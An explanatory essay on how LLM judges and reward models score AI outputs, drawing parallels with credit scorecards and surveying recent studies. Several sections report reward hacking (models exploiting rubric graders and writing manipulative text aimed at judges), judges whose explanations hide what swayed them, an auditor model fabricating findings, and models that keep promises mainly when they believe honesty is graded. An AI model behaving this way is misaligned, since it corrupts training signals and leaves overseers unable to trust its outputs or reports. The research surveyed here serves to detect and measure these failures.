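*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal computation of two judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a list of several thousand numbers. The researchers used a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to convert these numbers into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Each feature is meant to stand for one recognizable thing.

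The judges rated 1,600 news summaries from SummEval for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. For each criterion, the researchers found 42 to 87 features that were active more often on summaries experts had rated well, or on those they had rated badly. They then trained a simple predictor to estimate the expert ratings from those features. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Gemma's own coherence scores agreed with the experts' at 0.50, and the predictor's agreed at 0.68. For fluency, the figures were −0.42 and 0.56. For consistency, Gemma's own scores agreed more closely, at 0.64 against the predictor's 0.56.

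A judge can therefore contain information about quality that its score doesn't reflect. The size of the gap is less certain, because the predictor was trained on 1,280 expert-rated summaries and the judge was given none. Some of the predictor's advantage may come from learning how the experts used the scale. The fluency rubric also included formatting problems, and every summary in SummEval is in lower case, which may have affected the judge's scores.

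Haldar and colleagues looked up automatic descriptions of Gemma's features in a public database and found that they mentioned numbers and code rather than coherence or fluency. The features help predict what an expert would say, but they are not readable criteria that someone could give an author as reasons for a low mark.

### Scoring every possible word

A reward model's last step is a weighted sum, like a scorecard's. The network turns the prompt and response into thousands of numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results. A researcher can read the weights, but the numbers they multiply have no labels.

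Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied the criteria without naming anything inside the network. They gave ten leading open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model works with, about 128,000 in the Llama 3 family and 256,000 in the Gemma family. The search covers every one-token answer, but it can't go much further, since Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers.

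Two reward models from the same developer gave different results. The one built on Gemma put "LOVE" first and ranked "wonder" and "hope" highly. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" near the top. The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence for the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama model. Both models gave very low scores to some ordinary words for groups of people, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear unusually often in the rejected responses of safety training data, so the reward model learns to give the word itself a low score.

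The team compared the models' rankings with a human ranking of about 7,500 items, based on 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website who picked which of two items they ranked higher. The models' agreement with the human ranking averaged 0.29 on Kendall's tau, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. The reward models agreed more with each other, at 0.55. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings.

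The website's visitors aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words. One-word answers are also unlike the responses a reward model normally scores, though searches for high-scoring longer answers gave similar results. The task doesn't explain as easily why more common words tended to score higher. This held in several models even after the team controlled for how positive or negative each word was. That effect was strongest for the question about the worst thing ever, where eight of the ten models showed it. No rater was asked to prefer common words, and Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from the language model on which each reward model was built.

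### Standards that no rater supplied

A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, January 2026), tested that explanation. Developers usually start a reward model from an existing language model. The team scored words that a psychological dictionary sorts into agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships ("friends", "love"). They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

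Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma did. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In the Gemma group, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. In the Llama group, an average of 3.67 were communion words and 2.33 were agency words.

The same pattern appeared in the language models themselves, before any reward training. To measure it, the team used a standard result about training on rewards. If a model gives an answer probability p, training it on a reward r ideally changes that probability to

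q = p × exp(βr) / Z

where β sets the strength of the training and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives βr = ln q − ln p, plus a constant. Any two language models therefore define a reward, the one that would turn the first into the second. Very rare tokens can produce huge differences that never affect the output, so the team weighted each difference by the average of the two probabilities:

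score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

If Gemma gave "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gave it 45%, the score would be 0.25 × ln 9, or about 0.55. In the actual comparison of two small models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" scored lower than every token except a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama and a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

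The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with the same preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed only during about the first third of training. More data reduced it further, and roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But models from a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's reward models, which used a method that preserves more of the original language model, showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

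*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read six qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, from the internal numbers of reward models and ordinary language models. The classifiers averaged 75.2% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B before reward training, and between 76.1% and 79.6% for four reward models from the Llama 3 family. Most of what the reward models represented about these qualities seems to have been there before they learned from comparisons.

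Some of an evaluator's standards therefore come from people who never rated anything. They wrote web pages, books and forum posts, and a company's choice of texts and training methods turned these into a leaning towards freedom or love. The same texts are also useful, because an evaluator learns from them that a broken leg keeps people at home. But their influence makes it less accurate to describe a reward model as a summary of its raters' preferences. By contrast, a lender's points come from the repayment records in its sample, and Goldberg's formulas contained only the clinicians' own ratings. Two developers who buy the same labels can end up with different standards because they started from different language models, and they couldn't detect this from the labels.

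### Asking the judge for its reasons

A language-model judge can also explain its verdict in words, which no scorecard can do, but it is harder to establish whether the explanation is true. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a false label to each response in a pair, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapping the labels without changing the responses. If the swap changes the verdict, the label must have affected it, and the written explanation should include it.

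The team used six judges, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. On average, swapping the labels shifted the choice of response by 18 percentage points for the answers and 23 for the stories. The judges mentioned the labels in 10% of their explanations for the answers and 2% for the stories. Individual results differed widely from these averages.

| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift in verdicts (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
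|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Answers | Written in 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

If the label decides only a third of the verdicts, about a third of the explanations should mention it. By that standard, Gemma and Qwen seem to report the influence of dates reasonably accurately, but Claude 3 Haiku does not. The last row shows the opposite problem. Qwen often mentions the author's ethnicity, although it made almost no difference to the overall choice. Readers therefore can't rely on these explanations to tell which factors influenced a verdict.

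A judge that can't check the facts itself could defensibly prefer an answer labeled as recent or expert, but its explanation should then mention the label. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier and smaller test, also found that labels shifted verdicts, and none of the explanations mentioned them. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may disclose the influence of labels more often. Neither test had people do the same task, so they don't show that human raters would be more honest about what swayed them.

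Developers can require the judge to write down its evidence before scoring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models quote passages for each criterion, then score the responses using only those notes. The responses were mostly pairs of paraphrases, so neither was better. When the researchers gave the judges false labels and later revealed the true ones, judges that answered directly changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges using notes. However, judges using notes also called most pairs a tie, which was usually correct here and left fewer preferences to reverse. Locking the notes stops a judge from inventing evidence after its verdict, but a label could still influence which passages it quotes.

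The lender works out the reasons it gives Carla from the same points that led to her refusal, so they must reflect how the decision was made. An AI judge's explanation is a second piece of generated text. It may be accurate, but someone has to test it, for instance by changing what it cites and running the judge again.

### Building the reasons into the score

The remaining option is to construct a reward model whose score comes from things with names. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, use ten concepts, including correctness, safety and readability. A network first estimates how well a response does on each concept, and the score is then a weighted sum:

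score = w₁(prompt) × c₁(prompt, response) + … + w₁₀(prompt) × c₁₀(prompt, response)

The weights depend on the prompt, so correctness can count for more in a question about medicine than in a request for a poem. For any one prompt, the weights form a table of points, and a developer could calculate the reasons for a low score the same way as for Carla's.

The concept names are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. Here the estimates came from GPT-4o's labels, so even the estimate of "correctness" depends on another AI judge. One of the ten concepts is "helpfulness", which is close to what the whole score is meant to measure, so saying that a response lost points for being unhelpful explains little. The estimates can also suffer from leakage, where the number for one concept carries information about others because this helps to predict the final label. The number for "readability",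 for example, might partly reflect length. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models of this general type, warns that they can identify their concepts accurately and still give untrustworthy explanations, and that most evaluations check only accuracy.

Other researchers look for concepts that a network has already learned. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores trace back to a small number of automatically discovered features. Researchers using this method don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but they still have to work out what each feature means, which proved difficult with the summary judges. The software toolkit *reward-lens* (2026) includes a clearer case. In a reward model from the company Skywork, shifting the internal numbers in a direction that represents agreement raised the score linearly, but the model gave flattery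 lower scores. The toolkit's documentation interprets this as a preference for agreeing with what is correct.

There is less research than one might expect on how much accuracy is lost when a score is made readable. Laguna and colleagues report that accuracy in predicting preferences stayed about the same across different ways of choosing which concept labels to collect, but that comparison did not include an ordinary reward model. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that adding named features can improve accuracy. They added four to ordinary text-based reward models: length, toxicity, whether the response is a refusal, and similarity to the prompt. The chance of ranking a randomly chosen preferred response above a rejected one rose from below 74% to as much as 84%. The models still used the original text network, though, so the four features explain only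 part of each score. Better prediction from length and refusals may also mean a closer match to the raters' superficial habits.

The best estimate of how much accuracy an explicit formula loses comes from the four judges in *JudgeProfile*. Fine-tuning on all the labels beat the explicit 87-attribute formula by 1.4 to 3.5 points for three judges and lost by 3.6 for the fourth. Cutting the formula to six attributes lowered accuracy by at most another 1.4 points. A six-line scorecard can therefore keep most of the accuracy, at least when the target is other people's preferences, but the language model fills it in with judgments rather than recorded facts, as with any rubric.

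## Training a model against the score

The accuracy figures in the earlier sections come mostly from fixed sets of responses. When a developer trains a model to score higher, its responses change, and the figures may not hold for the new ones. An evaluator that does well on a fixed test can therefore be a poor training target.

### People who adapt to a score

Lenders have a mild version of this problem. Carla, whom the lender turned down, would have 105 points and get the loan if she cut her credit use to 80%. She could borrow from her sister to do that, apply the same day, and repay her sister a week later, but she would be no more likely to repay the lender. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when people change a recorded fact whenever they gain more from the better result than they lose by making the change.

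*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers the more general case, in which using a formula changes the population it makes predictions about. If D(f) is the population that results from using formula f, then

error of f in use = average error of f over the cases in D(f)

Before launch, the modeler can measure the error only on the old population. On the scale from the earlier example, a score of 105 points means a 5.3% chance of default, but Carla's real risk is still 10%. If 300 of every 1,000 borrowers with 105 points reached that score by Carla's method, about 6.7% of the group will default. The bank will see the extra defaults and can refit its formula.

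A language model in training adapts to a score far more than borrowers do. Borrowers need money or effort to change their records, and they can't undo a missed payment. A model can freely change any part of its response. Typically it writes several responses to each prompt, and the training procedure makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This process can find an evaluator's mistakes even if the model doesn't intend to. If the evaluator learned from labels, nothing like a loan default reveals those mistakes later.

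### Rare errors that become common

The previous section gave a formula for how training on a reward r ideally changes the probability of a response, q = p × exp(βr) / Z. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and a reward model scores them all correctly except for one odd kind, which it overrates by 10 points. The original model writes the odd kind once in 1,000 responses, so the average error is only 0.01 points. With β = 1, training raises the share of the odd kind to

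0.001 × e¹⁰ / (0.001 × e¹⁰ + 0.999) = 96%

and the average error to 9.6 points. Weaker training, with β = 0.5, holds the share to 13%, but the model then also learns less from the scores that are right.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that for any fixed average error, however low, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can produce a badly behaved system. Similar problems remain when the developer penalizes the trained model for moving away from its starting point, as the formula above does. They also prove that, for a given distribution, a low enough error guarantees good results. That error may have to be very low, however, if the data contain few of the responses that training will favor.

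Reward hacking is a rise in the training score that comes from the evaluator's errors rather than from better outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed it experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimized responses against those. The training score kept rising, while the score from the first reward model rose and then fell. Later researchers have mostly kept this design, with a stronger evaluator as the reference, and applied it to judges and rubrics.

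### Rubrics with a weak and a strong grader

A rubric might help, since it states what earns points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a language model, called the grader, decided which criteria each response met. The resulting score was the reward. In each field, one run used a cheap, weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B).

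A panel of three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results against the same rubrics. Its verdicts played no part in the training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited and calculated

rejected share = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

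| Field | Grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Rejected share during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader's scores rose sharply in both fields, while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. The problem also occurred in larger trained models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, whose rejected share in medicine also rose by about 25 points.

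The levels in the table are harder to interpret than the trends. A criterion that a grader credits for the first time is often borderline, so a grader whose judgments vary at random will produce some false new credits even if the model has learned nothing. But random variation would not make the share climb. Results on HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians, also support the trend. The model trained with the weak grader peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept its gains to the end.

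Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In about a third of the cases, the grader gave credit when the response met only part of a requirement. In another third, it gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out, and in most of the rest it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix was almost the same, so the strong grader seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree.

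### What the rubric leaves out

The result for the strong grader is more important. The researchers asked the same three panel models to compare the trained medical model's answers with those of the original model. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by 1.02 points. The answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The science model trained with the strong grader came closest to matching its original version, but the judges without rubrics still preferred the trained version on only 37.6% of prompts.

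A likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, disclaimer or heading. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault. The invented rubric for chest pain in the first section has the same flaw. It gives 8 of its 10 points for advising an ambulance and listing warning signs, so a model could add a page of doubtful warning signs without losing points. During training, answers went from meeting 28% of the "contains something" criteria to meeting 43%, while the share of other criteria they met fell slightly. The researchers stress that this is a correlation and that they have not yet tried reweighting the rubrics.

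The judges without rubrics also had criteria. Their instructions were to score five qualities, including conciseness, and to score a long answer with several errors lower than a short, accurate one. Most readers would probably agree with that rule, but it describes the trained model's weakness almost exactly, so the 78.4% may be somewhat high. The same model improved on HealthBench, whose rubrics also mostly reward inclusion.

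Explicit criteria alone don't make a rubric as safe as a credit scorecard. A scorecard also ignores unlisted facts, but the lender chose the listed ones because they predict default, and an applicant can't earn points by submitting a longer application. Training against a rubric can worsen qualities the rubric doesn't list as long as the listed ones improve, and a grader that applies the rubric perfectly will reward this.

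### Flaws planted on purpose

Nobody knows all the biases of an ordinary judge, so it is hard to tell when a model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known flaw. Their training score was an ordinary judge's rubric score plus a 0.5 bonus whenever a response had a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on a set of instruction-following tasks and a set of health tasks.

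The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting at widely different steps. The table compares the starting step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means successful responses had the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
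| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each set of tasks, the model found a feature sooner the more it went along with success. The training formula explains why. For a small amount of training, it implies that

change in a feature's frequency ≈ β × covariance(feature, score)

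If a share s of responses has the feature, the covariance here is the feature's covariance with the ordinary score plus 0.5 × s × (1 − s). The bonus contributes 0.005 when 1% of responses have the feature and 0.105 when 30% do, so it spreads the feature about twenty times as fast at the higher share. A rare feature therefore needs a positive covariance with the ordinary score to start spreading. In the two settings without exploitation (blessings in the instruction tasks and the fixed format in the health tasks), Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

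*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that contains the same covariance, to study features inside a language model. The researchers trained a model for 20 steps on school mathematics problems, with a reward that depended only on correct answers. Whether a feature became more or less active was associated with its initial correlation with the reward, although the size of the change varied. So a habit can spread because good answers happen to have it, even when no evaluator rewards the habit itself.

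An evaluator's bias towards a rare feature does little harm when it scores existing responses, but training a model against the score can make the feature common. The two failed cases suggest that this doesn't always happen, at least with a small model and a limited training run.

The models that exploited a bonus also became worse at following instructions. On a separate test of this ability, the original model scored 31.7. Training with the ordinary judge alone raised this to 33.3, while the three models that exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. Some of these models showed little or no decline on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language-model judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' tricks also raised their scores from the benchmark's judge.

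### Judges that reason before scoring

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before they give a score, and they do better on fixed tests. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they are also better to train against. GPT-OSS-120B was the reference judge and scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained three small language models against each of the main types of judge. Agreement with the reference is on a scale where 100 is perfect.

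| Judge | Agreement with the reference | Reference's score for the trained models at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, taught with the reference's own reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, taught with the reference's own reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning, taught from scores alone | 85.1 | Low |
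| 8B, reasoning, taught from scores alone | 86.0 | Low |

Agreement with the reference on a fixed test hardly predicted what happened in training. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point on that test, but only one produced models that the reference rated highly. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the reward hacking and reached a higher peak, but every model trained against them ended with a nearly top score from its own judge and a poor score from the reference. Giving the judge rubrics written by the reference slightly raised its agreement with the reference but did not prevent this.

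High scores in the table can come from manipulating the judge. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 responses from one of the highly rated models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. It had stopped doing what users asked and consistently wrote manipulative text aimed at the judge. The researchers rewrote the reference's instructions several times, but this did not solve the problem. The text also worked on a judge not used in the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the small Llama scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

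So the reasoning judges did not remove reward hacking. Their errors were probably similar enough to the reference's that both overrated the same responses. If the researchers had looked only at the reference's scores, as researchers in most studies of this kind have to, they would have reported a success.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers also optimize against a judge without any training. They have a model write several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how well this works on 5,000 prompts with four answers each, using

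recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random pick)

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels over all answers, which sounds respectable. Its recovery was only 21%.

A judge's scores can correlate strongly with the correct scores even when its recovery is zero. In an invented example, two answers to an easy question deserve 8 and 9 points, and two answers to a hard one deserve 2 and 3. A judge gives both easy-question answers 8 and both hard-question answers 2. The correlation over the four answers is 0.99, but recovery is zero because the judge's scores don't distinguish the better answer to either question. Landesberg found a less extreme case, in which the correlation among answers to the same prompt was only 0.27 and the judge gave equal scores to 67% of pairs.

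A lender doesn't have this difficulty, because its whole task is to compare different applicants. AI training usually compares several responses to the same prompt, so a good overall correlation can mislead there as well. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for AI research agents, also found that judges were less accurate when they had to pick the one sound result from a group than when they scored it against a single flawed one. Some of that drop is due to chance, because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates but at most a fifth of the time in these groups, which had four to seven flawed alternatives.

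Asking the judge to compare two answers recovers much of the lost information. In a test with two answers per prompt, this raised Landesberg's recovery figure from 21% to 61%. Comparisons also gave more robust rewards when Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model at Anthropic to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When they scored each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Even with comparisons, they had to include harmless models to keep false alarms rare.

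However, having the judge compare pairs of responses does not solve the problem. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a model trained against a reasoning judge that made such comparisons also learned to write manipulative text, and it scored even higher on Arena-Hard.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

The tricks so far exploit particular mistakes. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do the task well, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

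In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believes to test whether it follows the preferences of the automated grader or those of the company's leadership. They further trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader prefers one style of code and the leadership prefers another, and for the other copy, the preferences were swapped. If the two copies then write code differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

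The Apollo Research and OpenAI team applied this to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more strongly with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed much less over the run when the documents put two of the other authorities in conflict, so the later models had probably not just become better at absorbing the documents.

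In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 9% is as worrying as the 87%, because a developer who saw only the 9% would conclude that the late model keeps its promises. It does so mainly when it believes the grader is checking.

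The rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. These graders often ran tests on code, so the problem is not limited to graders that learned from labels. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports another replication attempt, which did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. That was a course project on a single model, but it is a reason not to assume that every training run produces the effect.

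Developers usually discourage narrow tricks by training on more varied tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during training. It predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more varied tasks can have the unwelcome side effect of favoring strategies that work on all of them, such as seeking reward.

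Suppose a developer trains a model for 1,000 steps. If every step uses the same type of task, a trick that works only on that type can be rewarded 1,000 times. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 types, each narrow trick can be rewarded only 10 times, but working out what the grader scores highly can still be rewarded 1,000 times. Variety may therefore suppress the crude tricks that developers can see and favor a strategy that they can't. The Olmo result suggests that other conditions matter too.

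### Stronger graders, early stopping and fresh labels

Defenders of learned evaluators can object, with some justification, that many of these experiments used weak graders and ran for too long. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the strong grader more than halved the loss of overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But many developers still choose weak graders because they are cheap.

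It is less clear how strong a grader has to be. The researchers compared their graders with about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each field, using an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, the strong grader 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. Models exploited the weak grader more and more but not the strong one, and the two differed by 4 to 6 points on this measure. The strong grader also matched the experts as closely as the panel did, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

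Most reference scores in this section come from other language models, and the manipulated reference in the reasoning experiments shows how badly that can go wrong. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defense, arguing that a constant bias in a reference judge shifts its curve up or down but doesn't make it fall while the training score rises. They concede that errors that change as the model trains could still distort the curve's shape. The planted flaws are the strongest evidence here because the researchers knew exactly which part of the score was undeserved.

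Early stopping works if the developer knows when to stop, but the training score doesn't show when that is. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that score was highest at or near the end, even where the panel's score had already begun to fall. They propose a signal that doesn't need a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns, and in every run it stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But the gap measures how well the model has learned to satisfy the rubric, so it would not reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

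An AI agent that reads the training logs can look for any kind of change. The best version of Wang and colleagues' agent found the start of exploitation in all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick works every time. The researchers trained models against scores from GPT-4o-mini and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference evaluator. With the full rubric, the largest model's reference score on science questions peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points. With half the criteria left out at each step, it peaked at 69.8% and then fell by 16.4 points. In medicine, the peaks were almost equal, at 31.2% and 31.5%. Dropout therefore reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it, and a developer who could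 stop training at the peak would gain little from it.

Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria as a group improved the results further.

The remaining reply is to collect new labels as the responses change, as a bank does when it refits a scorecard. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges under certain conditions, including that the population reacts weakly enough to each new formula, but a model in training reacts strongly. Mahmoud and colleagues mention updating the rubrics during training as a next step, so their experiments don't show how much it would help.

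New labels should correct for any trick that raters can recognize. For example, the science models trained on the full rubric ended up writing repeated headings and placeholder lists until they hit the length limit, which a person would notice at once. But if raters enjoy flattery, as users seemed to when a 2025 update made ChatGPT more flattering, or if they score confident answers half a point too high, new labels will contain the same mistake and training will reinforce it. By contrast, the bank refits its scorecard to actual defaults, which the loan from Carla's sister does nothing to prevent.

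## Records of scoring systems in use

A bank can refit its scorecard to actual defaults, but it can observe defaults only among the applicants it accepted. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described this in a 2017 paper, *The Selective Labels Problem*. The problem is worst when the people who made the earlier decisions knew something they did not record.

Suppose 100 applicants have 85 points, like Carla, and the bank's cut-off is 100. Loan officers make an exception for 20 of them whose employers they know, without recording why. One of the 20 defaults. The default rate at 85 points in the bank's data is now 5%, which corresponds to about 107 points on the scale used earlier. But if the bank had also lent to the other 80, 12 of them would have defaulted, so the true rate for the group is 13%. A modeler who trusts the 5% will give the whole group more points, and the bank will get 13 defaults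 instead of the 5 it expected.

That mistake comes to light because the new borrowers default. The opposite mistake can last indefinitely. If only 4 of the 100 would have defaulted and the bank lends to none of them, it never gets data that could prove it wrong. Default data are therefore much better at correcting a lender that is too generous than one that is too strict.

Lenders have tried several ways to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Reject inferencing extrapolates from the accepted applicants, which assumes that the officers' unrecorded reasons had no bearing on repayment. Lenders can also buy records of how the rejected applicants repaid other lenders, if any other lender took them. Or they can accept a random sample of people they would normally turn down, which is expensive. If a default costs $5,000 and a repaid loan earns $400, lending to all 100 people in the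 example would lose about $30,000.

Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose loan applicants are assigned to officers at random, and a lenient officer approves 90 out of 100 while a strict one approves 70. The bank knows how all of these loans turned out, so researchers can have a formula reject the 20 riskiest of the lenient officer's 90 borrowers, then compare defaults among the remaining 70 with defaults among the strict officer's 70.

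The problem may be smaller in practice than in the example. For *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (2004), Crook and Banasik had rare data on borrowers whom the lender would normally have rejected. Adding this data improved the scorecard only modestly, even when the simulated rejection rate was high, and the usual statistical corrections helped little.

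### Borrowers and lenders who adapt

US credit scores count cards on which a person is only an authorized user, such as a parent's card. By 2007, websites were selling strangers a place on accounts with a good record, a commercial version of the trick with Carla's sister. Fair Isaac announced that its next score would ignore all authorized-user accounts. It reversed that decision in 2008 because many spouses and children use these cards legitimately, and said it would instead screen out the purchased places, much as ETS screens for nonsense essays.

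Some people respond to a credit score by managing their debt better. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, in which emails telling borrowers that they could look up their score slightly reduced late payments.

Lenders have done more damage by adapting than borrowers have. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examines US subprime mortgages issued from 1997 to 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans to investors, they increasingly set interest rates using only the facts that investors would see, and ignored whatever else they knew. Borrowers who looked the same on paper became riskier, and a model fitted to the early years underpredicted later defaults. The defaults exposed the error only after investors had bought the loans.

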